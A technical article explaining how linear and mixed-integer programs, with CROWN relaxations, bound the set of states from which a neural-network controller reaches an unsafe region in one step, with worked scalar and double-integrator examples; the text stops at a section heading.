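# Bounding the states from which a neural controller reaches an unsafe set in one step, with linear and mixed-integer programs

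## Neural feedback loops and the states that lead to an unsafe set

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network chooses the control input. At each time step, the network receives the current state of a machine, such as a robot's position and velocity, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. The machine moves, and its new state goes back into the network. These controllers run fast and handle complicated tasks, but the usual training procedures don't guarantee what the machine will do from untested states. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, provides guarantees by computing with sets of states instead of single trajectories. Forward reachability starts with the machine's possible initial states and computes where it can go. Backward reachability starts with states that an engineer has marked as unsafe, such as positions inside an obstacle, and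 computes which states lead to them.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) proposed two algorithms for the backward problem, BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, for machines with known linear dynamics. An extended journal version, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022), added HyBReach-LP and, for nonlinear dynamics, BReach-MILP. All four algorithms compute boxes that are certain to contain the set of states that lead to the unsafe set, rather than computing that set exactly.

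### The loop

In the linear case the loop is

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, with u = π(x).

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the machine now, x⁺ is the same list one step later, and u is the control input. The matrices A and B and the vector c describe the machine, and the analyst knows them exactly. The controller π is a feedforward network, which means that numbers pass through its layers in one direction only:

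h₀ = x,

hₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖhₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, L − 1,

π(x) = W_L h_L + b_L.

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. All layers but the last then apply an activation function σ to every entry of the result. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The three LP methods also accept smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, while BReach-MILP requires a piecewise linear activation.

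The model also includes two bounded convex sets. The control limits U contain the inputs that the actuators can apply, and the operating region X contains the states that the engineer takes to be physically possible. X matters more here than in forward analysis because, as Rober and colleagues point out in the journal paper, a target set doesn't limit how fast the machine was moving before it arrived, and a very high speed widens the range of positions from which it could have come.

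### Target, backprojection and backreachable sets

The target set X_T is the set of states whose predecessors the analyst wants to find. In most of what follows it is an unsafe region. Two sets of predecessors matter. The backprojection set P contains the states that this particular controller sends into the target in one step:

P = { x ∈ X : Ax + Bπ(x) + c ∈ X_T }.

The backreachable set R contains the states from which some allowed input would do so, whether or not the network would choose it:

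R = { x ∈ X : Ax + Bu + c ∈ X_T for some u ∈ U }.

P is the set of interest. R does not depend on the network, so it is the same for every controller that drives the same machine with the same actuators.

If the controller respects the control limits, then P ⊆ R, because for any x in P, the input u = π(x) lies in U and leads into X_T, as membership of R requires. Without this condition, the inclusion can fail. Suppose x⁺ = x + u, with U = [−1, 1], X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = −x. Without the limits, this controller would send every state to 0, so x = 5 belongs to P. But no allowed input takes 5 into X_T, so 5 is not in R. An actuator limited to U would apply −1 and move the state to 4.

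Training does not force a network to stay within its limits. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, deal with this by building the actuator's clipping into the network. For an input with lower limit a and upper limit b, they append layers that compute

b − max(0, (b − a) − max(0, π(x) − a)).

This expression equals a when π(x) is below a, b when π(x) is above b, and π(x) in between. Two extra ReLUs per input therefore reproduce the clipping exactly, and the analysis can treat the longer network like any other. However, a method that only approximates ReLUs must approximate these two as well.

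The smallest useful example keeps the one-dimensional machine x⁺ = x + u, with U = [−1, 1] and X_T = [0, 1], and gives it the controller

π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x).

This is a network with one hidden neuron. Let X be any interval wide enough not to cut anything off. P then follows by hand, one side of zero at a time:

- For x ≤ 0 the network outputs 0 and the machine stays where it is. Only x = 0 is in the target.
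- For x > 0 the next state is x + 0.5x = 1.5x. This lies in [0, 1] exactly when x ≤ 2/3.

So P = [0, 2/3]. States between 2/3 and 1 are in the target now but leave it at the next step. The backreachable set is R = [−1, 2], because an input can move the state by at most 1 in either direction. R is four and a half times as long as P. For example, an input of 0.5 would move the state from x = −0.5 into the target, but the network does not output 0.5 at that state. The network's output stays between 0 and 1 everywhere on R, so the control limits do not affect the exact set P.

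### Why the network does not run in reverse

One approach to finding P is to start from the target, find the inputs u that lead into it, and then find the states for which the network outputs those inputs. With a linear controller, u = Kx, finding P is easy. If the target is a polytope (a region with flat sides) given by Hx⁺ ≤ h, substituting the dynamics and the controller gives H(A + BK)x ≤ h − Hc, which describes P directly.

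The plan fails for a neural network for two reasons. First, ReLU has no inverse, since an output of 0 could have come from any number at or below zero. In the scalar example, the input u = 0 comes from every state x ≤ 0, so tracing that value back through the network yields half the line. Everett and colleagues observe that sets traced back in this way quickly grow without limit. Second, the weight matrices generally have no inverse either. This would remain true with leaky ReLU, which is invertible because it scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. A layer that turns five numbers into one sends a four-dimensional set of inputs to the same output, and even a square matrix may map some direction to zero.

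Researchers have designed networks that are invertible by construction, and training procedures that push ordinary networks towards invertibility. Rober and colleagues rely on neither in the conference paper, because requiring invertibility would severely restrict the controllers they could analyse.

P is well defined even when the network has no inverse. For each pattern of which ReLUs are on (positive input) and which are off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the substitution above gives one polytope of predecessors. P is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. The scalar example has two patterns, which contribute the point {0} and the interval up to 2/3. A network with n hidden ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about a trillion for forty. Many patterns may contribute no states to P, but a method has to establish that.

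*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) gives the exact P for ReLU controllers in closed form. It represents P as a hybrid zonotope, which describes a set using both continuous and binary variables. Each hidden neuron adds only one binary variable, six continuous variables and five equations to the description of the network. But the set described is a union whose number of pieces can double with each binary variable, and even checking whether it is empty requires solving a mixed-integer program. Both papers by Rober and colleagues call the exact computation of P intractable, which is fair for large networks but too strong for small ones.

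Later work has moved this boundary but not removed it. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) extended the exact description to recurrent networks. To keep larger cases manageable, they added an option to cap the number of binary variables and approximate the remaining ReLUs. For nonlinear dynamics, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that no scalable algorithm solves for the backward set directly, and bounds it instead.

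### Linear and mixed-integer programs

The bounds come from solving optimisation problems. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. These constraints define a convex region with flat sides, so any locally best value is also the best overall, and large LPs are quick to solve. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also restricts some variables to whole values, here 0 or 1. In the worst case a solver must check every combination of these values, so each additional binary variable can double the work.

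Drawing a box around P requires the smallest and largest values that each state variable takes in P. Most of the conditions that define P can be constraints in an LP, since x ∈ X, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c and x⁺ ∈ X_T are linear as long as X and X_T have flat sides. The exception is u = π(x). In the scalar example, the pairs (x, u) = (−2, 0) and (2, 1) both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, because π(0) = 0. The feasible region of an LP contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so an LP cannot represent this condition exactly.

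BReach-LP, ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP replace the equation with linear inequalities that the network is known to satisfy. The problem remains an LP, but its constraints allow some pairs (x, u) that the network never produces. BReach-MILP represents the network exactly by adding binary variables that indicate which ReLUs are on.

### Outer and inner bounds

Replacing the network with inequalities gives only a range, from π^L(x) to π^U(x), that contains the control at a state x. An outer bound collects every x for which some input in the range reaches X_T, so it contains all of P. An inner bound collects only those x for which every input in the range reaches X_T, so it lies inside P. In the scalar example, suppose the range at x = 0.4 runs from 0.1 to 0.7. The next state is then somewhere between 0.5 and 1.1, so 0.4 belongs to the outer bound but not the inner one, although the true next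 state, 0.6, is in the target. If the target is an obstacle, the analyst needs the outer bound, because including a state by mistake only causes a false alarm, while leaving one out may lead to a collision. If the target is a goal, the analyst needs the inner bound, because the outer bound may include states that miss the goal. The 2021 method of Everett and colleagues computed inner bounds with an explicit formula that relies on every input in the range reaching the target, so Rober and colleagues needed a different construction for obstacles.

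Names and notation differ between papers. Everett and colleagues call R the "backward reachable set", while Zhang and colleagues use that name for P, as do Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. The FABRIC paper explains that it doesn't need to distinguish P from R because its method needs no bounds on the admissible inputs. It instead distinguishes states that may reach the target from states that must, because disturbances in its model can give a single state several successors even when the network is known exactly. A bar over P marks an inner bound in the 2021 paper and an outer bound in both 2022 papers, which share two authors with it.

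### The double integrator

The standard test system in this literature is the double integrator, a model of an object that moves along a line while the controller sets its acceleration. The state is a position p and a velocity v, one step lasts one second, c is zero, and

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = [0.5, 1].

Written out, p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u, the textbook formulas for constant acceleration over one second.

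Everett and colleagues took the system and the method for building its controller from Reach-SDP, an earlier forward method. They ran model predictive control, which at every step plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem and applies the first input of the plan. Each plan covered ten steps, with position limited to between −5 and 5, and velocity and input to between −1 and 1. They recorded 2,420 pairs of state and input and trained a network to imitate them. Both 2022 papers reuse the resulting controller, which has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons each. With only 51 weights and biases, the network is small enough that the true P can be estimated closely by simulating many sampled states.

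With two state variables, a box can be a loose bound on the states that lead to the target, a difficulty that cannot be seen in one dimension. If the target is the single state "at rest at the origin", solving the two equations backwards gives v = −u and p = 0.5u. With inputs between −1 and 1, the possible predecessors therefore form a slanted line segment from (p, v) = (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, −1). P contains only the points of that segment at which the network outputs the matching u. The smallest box around the segment is 1 wide and 2 high, and almost no state in it can reach the target in one step, whatever the controller does.

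## Why relaxing the controller needs a region that is not yet known

In the three LP methods, the bounds π^L(x) and π^U(x) that replace the network are linear functions of the state plus a constant. They come from CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to measure how much an input must change before a classifier's answer can change. The user supplies an input, such as an image, and a limit on how far it may change. CROWN returns linear bounds on the network's output that hold for every input within the limit but may fail outside it.

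With a classifier, the user chooses the region. In forward reachability analysis, the region is the set of the machine's possible starting states, which the analyst also knows in advance. Backward analysis starts without a known region, because the bounds must hold on P, the set that the analyst is trying to find.

### How the bounds depend on the region

CROWN begins with bounds on individual neurons. Let z be the input to one ReLU, and suppose that z stays between a lower limit z₋ and an upper limit z₊ while the state ranges over the region. If z₋ ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is exactly z. If z₊ ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is exactly 0. Only a neuron that can switch on or off, with z₋ < 0 < z₊, needs an approximation. The usual upper bound is the straight line through the points (z₋, 0) and (z₊, z₊):

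max(0, z) ≤ z₊(z − z₋) / (z₊ − z₋).

Both limits appear in the formula, so the line depends on the region. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals z₊|z₋| / (z₊ + |z₋|). This is 2/3 for an input that runs from −1 to 2, and ten times as large for one that runs from −10 to 20.

No straight line lies above the ReLU everywhere, because it would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above z for large positive inputs and a slope of 0 or less to stay above 0 for large negative inputs. Lower bounds that hold everywhere do exist, since both 0 and z lie on or below max(0, z) for every z. But a negative weight in a later layer turns an upper bound on a neuron into a lower bound on the network's output, so in most networks π^L and π^U both depend on the region. A tanh neuron has upper and lower bounds that hold everywhere, because its output always lies between −1 and 1.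 Over an unlimited region, though, those two constants are the best linear bounds available, and they don't vary with the state.

The scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u, X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), shows what a large region does to the answer. Its only hidden neuron has x as its input. Over the region from −r to r, the upper line for the ReLU is (x + r)/2, so

π^U(x) = 0.25(x + r).

At x = 0, where the network outputs 0, this upper bound is 2.5 for r = 10 and 25 for r = 100. With 0 as the lower bound, the outer bound on P contains every x in the region that some input between 0 and 0.25(x + r) moves into [0, 1]. For r ≥ 1, this is the interval [−r/5, 1], whose lower end goes to minus infinity as r grows. With r = 10, the outer bound is [−2, 1], while the true P is [0, 2/3].

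The result for r = 10 is in one respect worse than knowing nothing about the network. If the input can be at most 1, no controller can move the state from −2 into the target. The relaxed network permits an input of 2 at that state, because the line has to stay on or above the ReLU up to x = 10.

The dependency is therefore circular. Bounding P requires π^L and π^U, which depend on the limits z₋ and z₊ for every neuron. Computing those limits requires a bounded set of states that contains P. The set may be larger than P, which loosens the bounds, but it must contain all of P because the inequalities may fail on any part left out.

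### Dropping the network

In 2021, Everett and colleagues found a suitable set by ignoring the network. R contains P as long as the controller respects the control limits, so the analyst can bound R without any relaxation and then relax the network over that bound. Both 2022 papers use the same step.

In the form that Rober and colleagues use in the journal paper, the constraints for a linear machine are

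F = { (x, u) : Ax + Bu + c ∈ X_T, u ∈ U, x ∈ X }.

The input u is a free variable here. For each state variable, one LP finds the smallest value that it takes in F and another finds the largest. Together these values define a box R̄, the smallest box that contains R, and

P ⊆ R ⊆ R̄.

(The formulas in both 2022 papers label the minimum as the upper side of the box and the maximum as the lower side, which is a slip. The 2021 paper has them the right way round.)

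These LPs are small, and neither their number nor their size depends on the number of neurons. With n state variables and m inputs, there are 2n LPs, each with n + m unknowns. The double integrator needs four LPs with three unknowns each. The journal paper's quadrotor model, with six state variables and three inputs, needs twelve LPs with nine unknowns each.

R̄ is already an outer bound on P, but it is the same for every controller, good or bad. It is useful because it provides a region over which CROWN can relax the network. When the dynamics are nonlinear, it also limits the region over which BReach-MILP has to approximate them.

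In the scalar example, the constraints are 0 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The two LPs return x = −1 (at u = 1) and x = 2 (at u = −1), so R̄ = [−1, 2]. In one dimension, this box is R itself. Over this region, the upper line of the ReLU relaxation is at most 2/3 above the ReLU, compared with 5 over [−10, 10].

### The box for the double integrator

With two state variables, the box also contains states outside R. Suppose that the target is a position between 4.5 and 5 with a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, so that X_T = [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], and that U = [−1, 1]. Leave X aside for now. Solving the equations of motion backwards gives

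v = v⁺ − u,

p = p⁺ − v⁺ + 0.5u.

The velocity before the step therefore lies between −0.25 − 1 = −1.25 and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The position is smallest when p⁺ = 4.5, v⁺ = 0.25 and u = −1, which gives 4.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75. It is largest when p⁺ = 5, v⁺ = −0.25 and u = 1, which gives 5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 5.75. The box is

R̄ = [3.75, 5.75] × [−1.25, 1.25].

Its area is 5, which is 20 times the target's area of 0.25.

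This growth has two causes. Letting the input take any value in U makes the area of R 1.75, seven times the target's. The rest of the growth comes from drawing a box around R, which is a slanted six-sided region. Almost two thirds of the box lies outside R, including the corner (5.75, 1.25), where the object is already beyond the target and moving away from it. R contains the position 5.75 only with a velocity of −1.25.

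A neuron in the network's first layer receives w₁p + w₂v + b. This input varies by 0.5|w₁| + 0.5|w₂| over the target and by 2|w₁| + 2.5|w₂| over the box, which is four to five times as much. More neurons can therefore switch on or off inside the box, and the line for each of them is looser.

An operating region can shrink the box. If the analyst sets X to the limits of the planner that produced the training data, [−5, 5] × [−1, 1], the four LPs return [3.875, 5] × [−1, 1], which is 9 times the target's area instead of 20. This smaller box is valid only if the real machine never leaves those limits, and a network trained to imitate the planner won't necessarily keep the machine within them.

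### Controllers that exceed the control limits

If the actuator applies inputs outside U, R may not contain P. For example, if the scalar machine has π(x) = −max(0, x) and its actuator applies every output, every state from 0 upwards moves to 0, so P = [0, ∞). The LPs for R return [−1, 2], which omits every state above 2. The LPs that bound P search only inside R̄, so they miss these states too. An analyst would wrongly conclude that a machine at x = 5 cannot reach the target in one step.

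If the actuator limits the input to [−1, 1], states between 0 and 1 still move to 0, while states above 1 move down by 1. P is then [0, 2], and R contains it.

An analysis can also go wrong inside R if it relaxes the network without the actuator's limits. One example is π(x) = −3 · max(0, x) with the same actuator. Without the limits, a state x > 0 would move to −2x, below the target, so P would contain only 0. The real actuator applies −1 to every state above 1/3, which brings the states in [1, 2] into the target, so the true P is {0} ∪ [1, 2]. Over the region [−1, 2], the formula satisfies −2(x + 1) ≤ π(x) ≤ −3x. An analysis with these bounds returns [−1, 0] and misses all of [1, 2], although R contains it.

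Both problems disappear if the analyst makes the limits part of the network. Everett and colleagues do this by appending two clipping ReLUs for each input. They don't clip π^L and π^U directly where they leave U because the clipped bounds, though correct at every state, have corners, and the resulting constraints may no longer be convex. When CROWN relaxes the appended ReLUs, they advise using the constant 0 as the lower line. With clipping between a and b, the extended network outputs b minus the value of its last ReLU. If the lower line for that ReLU had a positive slope, it would fall below zero in part of the region, and the relaxed output could rise above b there.

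A machine whose actuators apply every output of the network needs a different fix. The proof that P ⊆ R requires only that U contain π(x) for every x in X, so U can be any bounded convex set with this property, whether or not it describes the hardware. For π(x) = −max(0, x) and X = [−10, 10], the outputs lie in [−10, 0]. With that interval as U, the LPs return R̄ = [0, 10], which is the part of P inside X. CROWN can compute such an interval when X is bounded, but this makes R̄ larger. Checking the outputs on R̄ alone would not be enough, since a controller's outputs may be within the limits for x in [−1, 2] but outside them at x = 5.

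The papers assume that the controller's commands stay within the limits. Rober and colleagues list this among the properties of the machine. They trained the network for their ground robot on commands clipped to between −1 and 1, but this does not guarantee that the network's own commands stay in that range.

### Machines for which R has no bounds

The LPs give a usable box only if R is bounded. When A is invertible, any predecessor satisfies x = A⁻¹(x⁺ − Bu − c), so R is bounded if X_T and U are. The double integrator and the ground robot both have an invertible A. When A is singular, some direction d satisfies Ad = 0, and adding any multiple of d to a state leaves its successor unchanged for the same u. A nonempty R therefore contains an entire line of states parallel to d, unless X excludes part of that line.

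A delay in the actuator is enough to cause this. Suppose that each command takes effect one step late, so that the machine has a position p and a stored command w:

p⁺ = p + w, w⁺ = u.

Let the target be all states with p between 0 and 1. Without X, the LPs allow arbitrarily large values of p, such as p = 1,000 with w = −1,000. But w is an earlier command, so it must lie between −1 and 1. If X includes those bounds on w, p can only range from −1 to 2, even if X places no limit on p itself.

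A matrix that is close to singular causes a milder form of the same problem. For the strongly damped system x⁺ = 0.01x + u, with U = [−1, 1] and X_T = [0, 1], R is [−100, 200]. If a ReLU takes x as its input, the upper line of its relaxation can be almost 67 above the ReLU's true output. Sampling a continuous-time linear system always gives an invertible matrix, but strong damping or a long time step can bring that matrix close to singular.

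The 2021 paper and the 2022 conference paper do not include X in these LPs. The journal paper adds it, assuming that X contains all possible previous states. For nonlinear machines, Rober and colleagues clip the state to X within the dynamics, as a physical speed limit would. They do not clip it for linear machines, because that would make the dynamics nonlinear, so X is only an assumption in their LPs. If the machine can enter the target from a state outside X, the outer bound may miss that state.

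### Objections to this starting region

Everett and colleagues warned in 2021 that R could be large and that the relaxation over it could be loose, so they split R into cells. In *DRIP*, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) identify the size of R as a major cause of loose bounds on P. They argue that earlier methods, including those with cells or binary variables, are "fundamentally hindered by initializing with the BR [backreachable] set".

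The wording overstates the difference. DRIP's algorithm starts from the same box, which it computes from U with the same LPs, and then uses each new bound on P as the region for the next relaxation. This improves on keeping the first region throughout. The objection is also weaker for methods that encode the network exactly. They too need limits on each neuron's input, but loose limits increase computing time without making the description of the network less accurate.

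In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues object that the method needs U, a set of bounds on the controller's outputs, before it begins. They note that tight bounds are often hard to find and that loose ones make the result highly conservative. This is less of a problem if the actuators saturate, because their specifications give U directly. If only the network determines the range of control inputs, its outputs over X must be bounded first. Akinwande and colleagues searched for suitable control bounds in their own experiments before running the journal paper's method, which they call HyBReach-MILP, as a baseline.

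Their own method starts from the whole operating region instead. They acknowledge that this makes the first bounds extremely loose, so they shrink the region in repeated rounds. They also credit DRIP with removing the need for bounds on the inputs. This is true of DRIP's refinement step, which accepts any starting set that contains P, but not of the complete algorithm. When a valid U is available, R̄ is a better starting set than a box-shaped X. The LPs already require x ∈ X, so R̄ never extends beyond X, and it is often much smaller.

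The FABRIC experiments do not show how much the choice of starting region matters. On a benchmark with a moving cart and the smallest of three networks, the baseline's set after five steps had a volume of 0.144, and the new method's set, before any shrinking, had a volume of 0.167. On a model of a car, again with the smallest network, the new method did better, with a volume of about 151 against the baseline's 1,840. But the two methods also approximate the nonlinear dynamics differently, and Akinwande and colleagues attribute the baseline's better result on the cart to this difference. On the harder benchmarks, the baseline often ran out of time, and its unfinished optimisations gave looser bounds.

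## Bounding one step with linear programs

BReach-LP shrinks the box R̄ by bringing the network back into the calculation. For a single time step, Rober and colleagues proceed as follows in the conference paper:

1. Find R̄ by solving two LPs for each state variable.
2. Run CROWN over R̄. This gives matrices Φ and Ψ and vectors β and α such that Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R̄.
3. Put these inequalities in place of the network and solve two more LPs for each state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. The results are the sides of a new box, P̄, which contains P.

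The paper's algorithm also lets the analyst split R̄ into cells. It starts with an empty set, runs steps 2 and 3 on each cell, and adds each resulting box to the set. Without splitting, R̄ is the only cell and the loop runs once. BReach-LP calls this one-step procedure once per time step. Any tool that returns valid linear bounds could replace CROWN.

### How CROWN bounds a network

CROWN first bounds each neuron by two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, the upper line is the one given earlier, s(z − z₋) with slope s = z₊/(z₊ − z₋). The lower line can be az for any slope a between 0 and 1. It equals the ReLU for positive inputs if a = 1 and for negative inputs if a = 0, and in both cases lies below the ReLU for inputs of the other sign.

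Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

½(a z₋² + (1 − a) z₊²).

The expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at one end: a = 1 if z₊ ≥ |z₋|, and a = 0 otherwise. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On two large image classifiers, the new rule increased by 19 to 26 per cent the size of the input change that the method could certify as harmless.

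These lines bound a neuron in terms of its own input, but the LPs need bounds in terms of the state x. CROWN gets them by back-substitution, which starts at the output and removes one layer at a time. Suppose one output of the network is c·h + d, where h holds the values of the last hidden layer. To bound this output from above, CROWN replaces each entry of h by its upper line if its coefficient in c is positive, and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. The lower line is correct for a negative coefficient because decreasing that entry of h increases the output.

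In symbols, let c⁺ be the row c with its negative entries set to zero, and c⁻ the row c with its positive entries set to zero. Let S and T be diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the upper and lower lines, and let t hold the constant terms of the upper lines, which are −s z₋. A neuron that is always on has both slopes equal to 1, a neuron that is always off has both equal to 0, and neither has a constant term. Then

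c·h + d ≤ (c⁺S + c⁻T)z + c⁺t + d.

The vector z of neuron inputs equals Wh′ + b, where h′ holds the values of the layer before. The right-hand side therefore has the same form as the original expression, c′·h′ + d′, with

c′ = (c⁺S + c⁻T)W,

d′ = d + (c⁺S + c⁻T)b + c⁺t.

CROWN repeats this until the preceding layer is the state. Then c′ is one row of Ψ and d′ is one entry of α. Swapping the roles of the upper and lower lines gives Φ and β.

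A controller with two hidden layers of one neuron each shows how the signs work:

π(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

The controller π outputs 0 for negative states, x for states between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. It can be written as π = 1 − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x), z₂ = 1 − h₁ and h₂ = max(0, z₂). On the region [−1, 2], the first neuron satisfies x ≤ h₁ ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. Substituting these bounds into z₂ = 1 − h₁ gives −1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, so the second neuron satisfies z₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ 2(z₂ + 1)/3.

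For the upper bound on π, the coefficient of h₂ is −1, so CROWN uses the lower line:

π ≤ 1 − z₂ = h₁.

The coefficient of h₁ is now +1, so the upper line comes next, and π ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. The weight between the two neurons is −1, but what matters is the sign of the coefficient that has built up on the way back from the output. The lower bound follows in the same way:

π ≥ 1 − 2(z₂ + 1)/3 = (2h₁ − 1)/3 ≥ (2x − 1)/3.

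CROWN needs lower and upper limits on each neuron's input before it can draw the lines. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's input is w·x + b. Over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths ε, it ranges exactly from w·x₀ + b − |w|·ε to w·x₀ + b + |w|·ε, where |w| is the vector of the weights' absolute values. In later layers, CROWN treats each neuron's input as the output of a shorter network, runs the back-substitution on that network, and applies the same formula to the result.

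These later limits can be loose. In the example, h₁ is never negative, so z₂ cannot exceed 1, but CROWN's limit is 2 because the lower line for h₁ falls to −1 at x = −1. With a limit of 1, the lower bound on π would be x/2, which is higher than (2x − 1)/3 everywhere in the region except at x = 2, where they are equal.

Each layer requires its own back-substitution, so the running time for K layers of N neurons grows as K²N³. Zhang and colleagues processed a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The controllers in the backward reachability papers have a few dozen neurons at most.

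Smooth activations use the same back-substitution with different bounding lines. The tanh function is concave for positive inputs, so a tangent lies above it there and the chord between the two input limits lies below it. For negative inputs, the chord lies above the curve and a tangent lies below it. If the input can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to the curve at a point right of zero. CROWN finds that point by binary search and builds the lower line the same way from the right end.

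### The linear programs and the proof

With the network's bounds available, the constraints of the second set of LPs are

F_P = { (x, u) : Ax + Bu + c ∈ X_T, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, x ∈ R̄ }.

For each state variable x_k, the lower side of P̄ is the minimum of x_k over F_P and the upper side is the maximum. As with R̄, the formulas in both 2022 papers swap the lower and upper labels, but the labels are correct in the algorithm listings.

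To prove that P̄ contains P, let Q be the set of states that have at least one suitable input in the relaxed range:

Q = { x ∈ R̄ : (x, u) ∈ F_P for some u }.

Three inclusions give the result.

- P ⊆ R̄, because the controller respects the control limits.
- P ⊆ Q. Take any x in P. By the first inclusion, x lies in R̄, so CROWN's inequalities hold there and the input u = π(x) satisfies them. By the definition of P, this input leads into X_T. The pair (x, π(x)) is therefore in F_P.
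- Q ⊆ P̄. If (x, u) is in F_P, then no entry of x can be below the minimum or above the maximum that the LPs find over F_P.

So P ⊆ Q ⊆ P̄. The printed proofs omit the condition x ∈ R̄ from the middle set. Without it, the third inclusion can fail, because the LPs search only inside R̄. The conclusion still holds, since P lies inside R̄.

Neither paper lists u ∈ U among the constraints in F_P. In the journal paper, Rober and colleagues explain that the description of the network already includes the control limits. This holds for a network that respects its limits, but linear bounds on the network can exceed them. Adding u ∈ U does not affect the proof, because π(x) lies in U for every state in P. The problem remains an LP, and the constraint confines the search to R instead of the larger box R̄.

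One step takes 4n LPs for n state variables, 2n for R̄ and 2n for P̄, so the double integrator needs 8 LPs and the quadrotor 24. The papers' formula gives 2n per step and cell because it leaves out the LPs for R̄. If X_T is a box, each LP for P̄ has n + m unknowns and 4n + 2m inequalities, where m is the number of inputs. For the quadrotor, that makes 9 unknowns and 30 inequalities. The LPs contain two inequalities for each control input however many neurons the network has, so the size of the network affects only the running time of CROWN.

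### The scalar example

In the scalar example, with π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) and R̄ = [−1, 2], the hidden neuron's input x has the limits −1 and 2. The neuron's upper line is 2(x + 1)/3. Since 2 is larger than |−1|, CROWN's rule picks the lower line with slope 1. Multiplying both lines by the output weight of 0.5 gives

0.5x ≤ u ≤ (x + 1)/3.

The remaining constraints are 0 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 2.

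To find the smallest x, use the largest input available. The next state has to be at least 0, so x + (x + 1)/3 ≥ 0, which gives x ≥ −1/4. To find the largest x, use the smallest input. The next state can be at most 1, so x + 0.5x ≤ 1, which gives x ≤ 2/3. The LPs return

P̄ = [−1/4, 2/3],

while the true set is P = [0, 2/3]. The box R̄ was 3 long and P̄ is 11/12 long, against 2/3 for P.

The upper end is exact because the lower line coincides with the ReLU for positive x, but the lower end is not exact. At x = −1/4, the relaxed network permits an input of 1/4, which would bring the state to 0, but the real network outputs 0, so the state stays at −1/4.

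Other lower slopes give valid but wider boxes in this example:

| Slope of the lower line | Area between it and the ReLU | Lower bound on u | Box from the LPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | [−1/4, 1] |
| 2/3 (as in Fast-Lin) | 1 | x/3 | [−1/4, 3/4] |
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | 1/2 | x/2 | [−1/4, 2/3] |

The smallest area doesn't always give the smallest box. Consider the same machine with π(x) = −0.5 · max(0, x) and X_T = [−0.5, 1]. Here R̄ = [−1.5, 2] and the rule again picks slope 1. Because the output weight is negative, the lower line limits the input from above, with u ≤ −0.5x, and the LPs return [−1, 2]. With slope 0, the limit is u ≤ 0 and the LPs return [−0.5, 2], which is exactly P. The area depends on the bounds over the whole region, whereas the box depends only on how tight they are near the edges of P.

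Both slopes are valid, so an analyst who is unsure which to use can run CROWN twice and give the LPs both sets of inequalities. This doesn't help in the first example. The combined constraints on (x, u) form the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 1), which is the smallest convex set that contains all the network's input–output pairs on [−1, 2]. With these constraints, the smallest x the LP finds is still −1/4. No linear inequalities that hold over the whole region can do better, so any improvement requires a smaller region or cells.

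### When the linear programs have no solution

All the LPs for P̄ have the same constraints, so they are either all feasible or all infeasible. If the solver reports that they are infeasible, Q is empty and so is P. No state in X then leads into the target in one step, provided the assumptions hold. If the LPs for a single cell are infeasible, the cell contains no state in P and the analyst can discard it.

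In the conference paper, Rober and colleagues describe an empty P as the ideal case, in which the controller always avoids the obstacle. For many machines this case cannot occur. Suppose that A is invertible, that the controller's outputs stay in U, and that X is large enough not to exclude any predecessors. Pick any point y in the target and consider the map

x ↦ A⁻¹(y − c − Bπ(x)).

Let S be the set of states from which some input in U reaches y. The map sends S into itself. S is convex and bounded, and the map is continuous because the network is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map leaves at least one state in S unchanged. That state satisfies Ax + Bπ(x) + c = y, so it belongs to P.

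Every point of the target therefore has a predecessor, however well the controller avoids obstacles. This is true of the ground robot, for which A is the identity matrix. At best, the controller keeps P inside the obstacle, so that no state outside the obstacle leads into it.

For such a machine, an infeasible LP over the whole of R̄ is a warning that an assumption is wrong. Suppose the scalar machine's controller always outputs 5, but the analyst has set U = [−1, 1]. The LPs are infeasible because no state x in [−1, 2] puts x + 5 in [0, 1]. If the actuator does apply that output, every state between −5 and −4 enters the target.

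### Why the box is larger than P

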